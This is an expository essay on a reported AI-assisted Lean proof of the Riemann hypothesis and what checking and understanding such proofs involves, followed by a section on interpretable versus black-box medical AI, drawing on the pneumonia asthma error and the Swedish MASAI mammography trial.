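Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in a different form. He studied the zeta function. It equals the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and it can be extended to every other complex number except $s = 1$. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

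Levent Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he and Claude began working in earnest on the Riemann hypothesis on 6 October. By 16 November they had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers related functions that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and the proof, but no ordinary paper. The proof was 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files, which he wrote with Claude in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

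The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, and the non-profit that develops Lean certified that the proof was correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement.

Alpöge chose the general approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports a footnote in which he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

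Alpöge also mentioned a written draft of more than 250,000 pages. Many outlets repeated the number, and Nautilus (2026) gives it as the length of the solution. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later said it was a joke and apologised for it.

### What a proof checker does

In Lean, a proof of "if $n$ is even, then $n^2$ is even" works like a function in a program. It takes a number and a proof that the number is even, and returns a proof that the square is even. Given 6 and a proof that 6 is even, it returns a proof that 36 is even. Lean reports an error if the inputs are 7 and a proof that 7 is odd, because the second input has the wrong type. A long proof consists of a huge number of such pieces, and a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that their types match. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*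 (2026) points out that once a proof passes, nobody has to read it to know that it proves its statement.

Mathematicians therefore did not have to trust Claude. It may have made thousands of mistakes on the way, but they don't matter if the final version passes the checker. A reliabilist would say that belief in the theorem depends on how reliable the checker is, and the checker is a far simpler program than Claude and much easier to test. People still had to trust the kernel, the axioms, and the match between the formal statement and the real problem.

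A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that developers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files and ran the proof through checkers developed independently of Lean. HeadTopics reports that one of these, nanoda, accepted it in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. With a third checker, lean4lean, five files hit a limit on the number of steps, but they passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

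According to Mint, con-leche and a checker called con-ron also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Lean files can run other code while they compile, so a dishonest author might try to interfere with the check. To guard against this, the testers exported the finished proof as data that cannot run code and checked the export.

An error could also enter through the axioms, the assumptions that a proof starts from. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), based on a lecture given before Alpöge's announcement, uses the Riemann hypothesis as its example. Lean had a statement of the hypothesis, but with "sorry" in place of the proof. A user could also add the hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

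Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland found that Alpöge's proof depends only on the standard three, which *The Riemann-Siegel remainder as a fractional summand* (2026) names. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third makes equivalent objects equal once a proof has grouped them together. Mathematicians use all three constantly, mostly without thinking about it.

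No proof checker can verify that the formal statement is the one people care about. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. If someone carelessly allows zero when formalizing the theorem, $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$ is a solution, and Lean will certify an apparent disproof.

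This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of it in Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it is roughly this:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The condition $s \neq 1$ is needed because Lean functions must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one to $\zeta(1)$ even though the zeta function is undefined there. A number theorist can check this line in a minute. The line also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but Loeffler and Stoll had used their definitions to prove known theorems about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions were wrong. Sutherland confirmed that Alpöge's proof was about Mathlib's statement. He also used the proof to prove another statement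 known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

None of these checks required anyone to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true, so people were certain of the proof before they understood it. By contrast, mathematicians had understood Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for about thirty years before *Calabi-Yau at 50* reported that Claude had completed a Lean version in eleven days, in some fourteen million lines. That formal check made people more certain of an argument they already knew.

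### From 17 million lines to an argument

Although Claude is a black box, anyone can read every step of its proof in the files. But there are far too many steps, and nothing shows which ones matter. Even a perfect account of Claude's internal computation would not necessarily help, because mathematicians mainly want to know why the hypothesis is true, and they have to study the proof to learn that.

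An account of how Claude found the proof might still be useful. The Fields Medalist Terence Tao notes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that authors help others absorb a result by describing their insights and false starts, and that current AI tools are quite opaque about theirs.

AI proofs may also be hard to read because of how they are built. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results they cite. Proofs from different AI runs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs. The AI tended to build long chains from basic tools where a person would cite a later, more powerful result. A reader would recognise Pythagoras's theorem if a proof cited it, but might not notice it if the proof rebuilt it from facts about triangles.

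Alpöge himself said on 24 November that the code was "full of garbage". The next day, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, several colleagues and Claude released two shorter versions. One has about 76,000 lines, 99.6% fewer than the original, and the other is more readable and has about 300,000. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the new code keeps the five main theorems and passed independent checks. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives 113,000 and 477,000 lines, but those figures include comments and blank lines.

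The readable version is about four times as long as the compact one, so shortening a proof and explaining it are partly different tasks. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) similarly distinguishes code that only has to verify a statement from code that works through an argument in a form people can also read. Alpöge's original files were clearly the kind that only has to verify.

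Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then published a guide that explains the basic argument in 15 steps. The idea behind it is easier to understand if you start with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Alpöge describes his and Claude's argument as a descendant of that proof.

A polynomial of degree $D$ that is not zero everywhere has at most $D$ zeros, even counting repeated zeros more than once. For example, $(x-1)^3$ has degree 3 and a single zero at 1, which counts three times. This bound can be used to show that a set has few points. If such a polynomial has degree 12 and a zero that counts at least three times at every point of the set, then the set has at most four points. In general, if the polynomial has degree $D$ and each of these zeros counts at least $m$ times, the set has at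 most $D/m$ points. The skill is in making $m$ large without raising $D$ too much.

Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn highly symmetrical functions of one kind into another kind. Each link in the chain serves part of the purpose of a repeated zero. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a passage from the note in which Alpöge says he was amazed, for example, that Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$ to study primes up to $X$.

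According to Root.cz, a central idea in Rubinstein's guide is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. In the actual proof, the conflict leads to estimates with the exponent 1/2, the same exponent as in $\sqrt{x}$. This outline shows roughly what sort of argument the proof uses, but not why the necessary objects exist. Proving that they do presumably takes up most of the 76,000 lines.

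There are also two complete accounts in ordinary mathematical language, a 1,687-page one from the rh-lean-roadmap project and a 1,155-page one by Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did much of the writing, and Root.cz notes that nobody has yet independently reviewed either in full.

Mathematicians have already made sense of a related AI proof, which OpenAI announced on 6 October. It proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance away from the line where the real part is 1. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that this proof combined many things people had toyed with but never managed to put together. His first impression of the Riemann proof was that it was completely different, so it may take longer to understand.

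### Extending the method

On 29 November Axiom Math, an American start-up that builds AI systems for proving theorems, announced that it had extended the method to more zeta functions. Each of these belongs to a number field, a system made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. The zeta function of the field made by adding $\sqrt{-1}$ is a product of two functions that Alpöge and Claude had already dealt with, but this approach does not work for the field made by adding a root of $x^3 - 4x - 1$. Axiom's result covers two large classes of number fields, which include both of these examples.

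Inc. Russia reports that Axiom released a 73-page paper and about 1.33 million lines of Lean code. Unlike Alpöge's proof, the code takes three published theorems as extra axioms. Root.cz reports that an independent check on 30 November found that the code compiled and used exactly those three extra axioms, but people still had to confirm that the Lean versions matched the published theorems.

The extension may be a sign that people now understand the proof. Mathematicians often test their grasp of a method by trying it on a new problem, because they have to work out which steps depended on special features of the old one. Alpöge had also predicted in his note that the method would extend this way, which suggests he had some idea of its scope.

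But an AI prover could also have adapted the old proof by trial and error, with Lean rejecting whatever failed, and the certified result would look the same. Go professionals could likewise adopt an engine's corner patterns without knowing why they worked. A mathematician would give better evidence of understanding by predicting, before anyone ran a prover, which zeta functions the method can handle and where it will fail. Axiom's paper may help people make such predictions, but the extension doesn't show that anyone can yet.

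### Three other results from 2026

Other AI results had a different gap between answer and explanation. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. The model proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that this took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof that a breakdown can happen without any outside force. Hindustan Times reported a few days later that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the Lean statement matched the real problem, and that the two had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

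OpenAI released a Lean proof and a written manuscript together. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says that the proof follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Specialists therefore had a starting point that they largely lacked with the Riemann proof.

In May an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, as when they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős thought that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of such pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In this case, mathematicians soon wrote their own exposition, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*,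 which *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) cites alongside OpenAI's report.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude found in July, is so short that nobody needs Lean to check it. The conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as the one that takes $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2, y)$. Mathematicians arrange a map's derivatives in a table and calculate a number from it called the determinant. For this map the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, which takes $(x, y)$ to $(x - y^2, y)$, undoes it. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is a nonzero constant always has such an inverse. Claude found a map in three dimensions that has such a determinant but no inverse. Confirming this only requires calculating the determinant and checking that the map sends two different points to the same place.

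Even so, Tao wrote a post titled *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, which *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites. According to Nautilus, by "digestion" he means absorbing a proof, simplifying it and putting it in context. Even a short proof can need explaining, since anyone can confirm the counterexample in a few minutes without learning where it came from or whether there are others like it.

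### Whether an answer is enough

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two senses of "proof". A *logical* proof is a valid derivation that a machine can check, and an *intelligible* proof is an argument whose ideas mathematicians can grasp, share and use. They think a genuine proof has to be both. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated derivation without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. They were writing about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which they thought might be an answer but not a solution, but their distinction fits the first release of the Riemann proof even better.

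They add that an intelligible argument with gaps can also hold mathematicians back. For example, on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, calls it credible, but Masullo said it wasn't ready to submit. Masullo presumably understood his argument much better than Alpöge understood Claude's, but only Alpöge could be sure that his proof was correct.

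*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. Some failed proofs have taught mathematicians a great deal. The paper also discusses a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, in which an oracle can say whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent new concepts and methods while they search for proofs.

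Weatherall and Wolfson argue against what philosophers call the Standard View, on which an ordinary proof justifies a theorem because someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Jeremy Avigad, who defends a version of this view, agrees that proofs have virtues besides justification, which removes much of the disagreement. A Lean proof can fully justify mathematicians in believing the Riemann hypothesis while giving them very little of what they wanted from a proof.

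On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a letter warning that AI companies' rush to solve famous problems could do lasting harm to mathematics. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. Tao, who signed the letter, had explained in his August essay that people usually had to develop techniques, train students and write textbooks to solve a hard problem, so mathematicians could use solved problems as a rough measure of that other work. Solved problems stop working as a measure if a company optimises for them alone.

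Tao describes the stages a result should go through. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and eventually it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. AI has greatly sped up finding and verifying proofs, so he expects proofs to pile up waiting for the later stages. In October OpenAI released more than 700 results at once, in a release that mathematicians now call "The Drop", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Nautilus reports that OpenAI has already retracted some of the papers because of mistakes.

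The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing" from what Alpöge and Claude did, which he compared to strip-mining. That seems a fair criticism of the 17 million lines, but less fair now that Rubinstein's guide exists.

An answer known to be certain is arguably already useful knowledge, even if nobody understands the proof yet. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, depend on the generalised hypothesis. For example, one version of Gary Miller's test for prime numbers tries every whole number up to $2(\ln n)^2$, which is about 106,000 values if $n$ is near $10^{100}$. If $n$ isn't prime, at least one of these values will reveal it, but mathematicians could prove this only by assuming the generalised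 hypothesis. Now they know that the test always works, and a programmer can use it without understanding the proof. Mathematicians do much the same when they cite a theorem from another field without having read its proof.

How much people learn from an answer alone also depends on what they believed before. Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," the Fields medallist James Maynard said. The unit distance and Jacobian results, by contrast, showed that two old conjectures were false, so people learned something important just from the answers.

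AI may also be able to supply the explanation. Claude wrote the code and the explanations for the shortened Riemann proof within five days of the original release. De Toffoli and Duede themselves expect future systems to produce proofs that are both certified and intelligible. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and is joining OpenAI's safety team, told Understanding AI that AI will very soon be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do now (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

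Tao agrees that AI exposition will improve, but he worries that it can be too polished. When people write up a proof, the parts they found hard tend to show, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. AI companies seem able to fix this, for instance by training models to mark the difficult steps. An explanation of a Lean proof also has a big advantage over a language model's explanation of a chess move, because readers can compare each step with code they know to be correct.

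Some mathematicians think Alpöge should have waited until he could explain the proof. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Claude had found a smaller result about the zeta function a few months earlier. In that case, Anthropic says, Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, did examine the work to understand it and see how it related to earlier research.

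Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended the release. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote. Calegari probably has the better argument, because Rubinstein and others could start explaining the proof within days, and Alpöge had been open about how little of it he understood.

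## Medical AI: an asthma error and a screening trial

A doctor deciding whether to send a pneumonia patient home can't verify a predicted risk of death the way a mathematician can verify a theorem with a proof checker. Hospitals need other evidence, and two well-known cases seem to support different kinds. In the 1990s, researchers discovered a dangerous error in models of pneumonia risk because they could read one of the models. In the 2020s, a Swedish trial showed that a black-box system was useful in breast cancer screening, without anyone having to explain how it worked.

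### How asthma came to look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors would then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer for people who don't need a hospital. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the team also tried a method that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

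Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 25 of 100 died (25%) | 70 of 1,000 died (7%) |
| No asthma | 30 of 1,000 died (3%) | 1,080 of 9,000 died (12%) | 1,110 of 10,000 died (11.1%) |

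Patients with asthma die more often than other patients under both intensive and ordinary care. But they die less often overall, because 90% of them get intensive care, compared with 10% of the others. With this confounding, a model that has no information about care attributes the benefit of intensive care to asthma. If the hospital trusted the model and gave ordinary care to the 900 patients with asthma who now get intensive care, about 225 of them would die instead of 45.

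Researchers normally test a model on patients it was not trained on. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, they trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352 from the same dataset. Doctors with the same habits had treated both groups, so asthma looked protective in both.

Such a test can even give the mistaken model a better score. In the invented hospital, a test sample with 300 asthma patients would include about 21 deaths. A model that predicted a 7% risk for these patients would match that death rate exactly, while a model that predicted 25%, the risk a doctor needs to know before withholding intensive care, would look badly wrong.

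Testing the model at other hospitals might not have helped either, since doctors there probably also took asthma seriously. The distribution shift would have come from using the model's predictions to decide who got intensive care, which would have changed the pattern of care.

### Reading the error off a graph

The 2015 paper used an inherently interpretable model called a generalized additive model, which adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

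$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $x_j$ is the patient's value for feature $j$, such as age, and $\beta_0$ sets the average risk. Each $f_j$ is a curve that the model learns from the data and that people can view as a graph. The last sum covers pairs of features that matter in combination. The pneumonia model used 46 single features and only 10 pairs.

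With $\beta_0$ at about −2.2, a patient with no other contributions has a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. The total of −0.85 corresponds to a risk of $1/(1+e^{0.85})$, or about 30%. Nothing else goes into the prediction, so the graphs explain it faithfully.

The graph for asthma showed a contribution below zero, which any doctor would find odd. Caruana and colleagues could remove the term or redraw it above zero. Doctors would have to use medical knowledge to decide how far above zero it should be, because too few asthma patients went without intensive care for the data to show this. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be riskier, because the graphs for related features can change, and wheezing, for instance, might pick up some of the false effect.

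The same model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too got earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the rule-based method had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, though the neural network had probably learned the same misleading patterns.

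The original team had feared this. They could have repaired the network's asthma error, for example by retraining it without asthma as an input, but they rejected the network because they had no way to know what else was wrong with it. Perhaps pregnant women also got extra care, and the network had learned to recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose models they could read. It had made the asthma error too, but they could fix that by changing one number.

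Reading a model helps only if the reader knows enough to recognise a mistake. The asthma term stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge, but a false pattern that looked plausible might have gone unnoticed. Caruana and colleagues found small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 and could not tell whether these came from retirement, from doctors treating very old patients differently, or from chance.

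The readable model was also about as accurate as the black boxes. These are the AUROC scores for the pneumonia task and for a larger one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
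| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but in the 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. On another pneumonia dataset, neural networks had scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77, so choosing a readable model could have meant losing a lot of accuracy at the time.

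The model for returning patients is harder to read because it has 4,456 terms. A doctor can look at the half-dozen terms that matter most for one patient, but finding a mistake like the asthma error among thousands of graphs would take great patience.

Someone might also have predicted the asthma problem without reading any model, by asking how the hospitals had produced their data. The records could show who died under the usual care, but the doctors wanted to know who would die without it. In his slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under the usual care. It becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to choose the care. In practice, people thought of this only after they saw the rule about asthma.

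### Rudin's rule and its limits for images

The pneumonia case supports Rudin's view that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. She also argues that interpretable models can become more accurate than black boxes once people act on what they learn from them. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The interpretable models revealed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

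Simple models are also easier to use correctly. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, a tool that needs 130 entries per person will have at least one wrong entry for about 73% of people. With three entries, the figure is about 3%.

Rudin also has a technical reason to expect good simple models in many fields. When data is limited, many different models usually fit it about equally well. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one, though finding it may take a lot of computing and expert time. She presents this as a theory, and it seems plausible for a table of 46 medical features, where several methods scored within 0.02 of each other.

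Rudin suggests a law under which nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey from her group, would instead require the user to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. According to the survey, this would rule out black boxes for nearly all such decisions. It probably would, since it is very hard to prove that nobody could build a better simple model. Her milder proposal seems more workable. It would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

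Her case is weaker for images, because the brightness of one pixel in a mammogram means almost nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be useless. She instead proposes interpretable neural networks for images. One such network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. The network actually reaches its answer by adding up these similarities, and it was about as accurate as the black-box network it was based on.

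But a neural network still determines what counts as similar. A radiologist using such a system could learn that a shadow resembled an earlier tumour without learning which aspect of the shadow the network had matched. The comparison might look convincing even if the network had matched the grain of a particular scanner's images.

### A black box in breast cancer screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. This takes a lot of time, and many countries have too few breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could reduce the work without letting more cancers through. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how it worked:

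1. A radiographer took the images, and a computer then randomly assigned the examination to one of two groups.
2. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI.
3. In the other group, a deep learning system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
4. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
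5. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists looked at the images without the marks first.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next screening.

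| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it, a reduction of 44.3%.

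ecancer reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, which is too strong. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a reduction of a third or an increase of nearly a fifth. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and the result only just met that standard. This is good evidence that AI didn't make screening much worse at preventing interval cancers. It doesn't show that AI made it better.

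Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the groups were nearly the same size, most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have come to light within two years if screening had missed them. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught very early, and others may have been harmless ones that would never have caused symptoms. Finding harmless cancers, which doctors call overdiagnosis, would raise the 80.5% figure without helping anyone.

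*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, points out that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. It may be right, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Explaining Transpara's scores wouldn't show whether there was a benefit, because that depends on how the tumours would have grown.

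### Why randomisation deals with the asthma problem

The pneumonia test compared a model's predictions with what had happened under the old pattern of care, while MASAI measured what happened when radiologists used an AI's predictions. Women in MASAI were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support, so the two groups should have had similar proportions of women with dense breast tissue, a family history of cancer or any other relevant factor, including factors nobody thought to record.

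Suppose Transpara had learned to treat a dangerous sign as harmless. Women with that sign would have received low scores, so only one radiologist would have read their images, and some of their cancers would have been diagnosed later as interval cancers. The trial would have counted these cancers even if nobody had identified the sign.

The pneumonia researchers had also planned a clinical trial, but they thought the neural network was too dangerous to use in one. A trial could have revealed the asthma error only after the network had put asthma patients at risk. The Swedish researchers could go ahead because a radiologist still read every mammogram and earlier studies of past images had been encouraging. After about 80,000 women had taken part, they also checked that AI-supported screening was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000. The pneumonia team relied on being able to read the model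 to protect patients before there was evidence from use, while in Sweden the radiologists provided much of that protection.

A randomised trial can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and a new system raises their death rate from 8% to 16% while lowering everyone else's from 10% to 9%. The overall rate goes from

$$0.05 \times 8\% + 0.95 \times 10\% = 9.9\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.05 \times 16\% + 0.95 \times 9\% = 9.35\%$$

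The trial would show an improvement, and researchers would find the harm only if they looked at asthma patients separately. A readable model could have given them a reason to do so. Gommers and colleagues checked some groups and found that the share of cancers caught at screening was higher with AI across ages and levels of breast density. They could not check for differences by race or ethnicity because the screening trial did not collect that information.

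### New scanners, new populations, new software

All the women in MASAI lived in one part of Sweden. The trial used one model of mammography machine and version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, read the images at a single unit. A screening programme that differs in any of these ways might get different results.

A different scanner could affect the system without anyone noticing. Suppose it produced slightly softer images, and half of the examinations that should have scored 10 now scored 9. One radiologist, instead of two, would then read those examinations. A hospital could catch this fairly easily by checking whether about a tenth of its examinations still scored 10, even without knowing why the scores had fallen. The problem would be harder to notice if the proportions stayed the same but the wrong women got the high scores. The hospital would then have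 to track which women developed cancer.

The position paper also cites non-randomised studies that found 17% and 18% more cancers when radiologists used AI. These studies give some reason to think the benefit isn't limited to the Swedish programme, though they could be affected by the kind of confounding that MASAI avoided.

Hospitals don't always test a system where they use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had not recognised how poor it was because each saw only one alert at a time, but an ordinary performance test was enough to reveal the problem.

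Software updates are a harder problem. MASAI began in April 2021 and published its results on interval cancers in January 2026, so the evidence is about software that was nearly five years old by then. It isn't feasible to follow 100,000 women for two years after every update. The developer could instead run old mammograms through both versions and examine the cases where they disagree. If the versions disagree on only a few cases, the trial's results probably still apply. Lång, who led the trial, recommends continuous monitoring for any programme that introduces AI.

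An explanation could help people decide what to monitor. For example, someone who knew that a network for detecting Covid-19 relied on text markers in chest X-rays would expect it to be less accurate at a hospital that labels its images differently. Testing the network at that hospital could also reveal the drop in accuracy, but wouldn't show which other hospitals might have the same problem.

### Whether doctors and patients need the reasons

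The philosopher London would probably find MASAI's evidence more important than any explanation of how the system works. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. He argues that less accurate models put patients at risk, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence that they bring other benefits.

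The history of breast cancer treatment supports him. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. The explanation was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false.

Hatherley and colleagues reply in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it, and that experts are especially likely to reject advice from a system they find opaque. Designers may therefore have reason to build an interpretable system even if clinicians' preference for one is only a prejudice. Some clinicians also don't need maximum accuracy. One pathologist wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas, since pathologists would examine those areas themselves.

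They add that better diagnoses don't automatically lead to better health, because the result depends on what doctors do with them. For example, Sánchez describes a trial in which fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with help from GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The trial did not show why the doctors failed to benefit.

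This is a good argument for testing the doctor and the medical system together, as MASAI did, rather than judging the system by its accuracy alone. It doesn't show that doctors need an interpretable system. GPT-4 can give reasons in fluent English, and the doctors still gained little from it.

Patients may have a stronger complaint when a system recommends a treatment. A doctor who prescribes lithium can say that it has helped similar patients. If a black box recommends a drug, the doctor may not know even that, or which facts about this patient led to the choice. The system might give more weight to a longer life, for example, when the patient would rather have less pain. Patients also find it easier to accept bad news, or to continue a treatment with unpleasant side effects, if their doctor can explain the reasons in their case.

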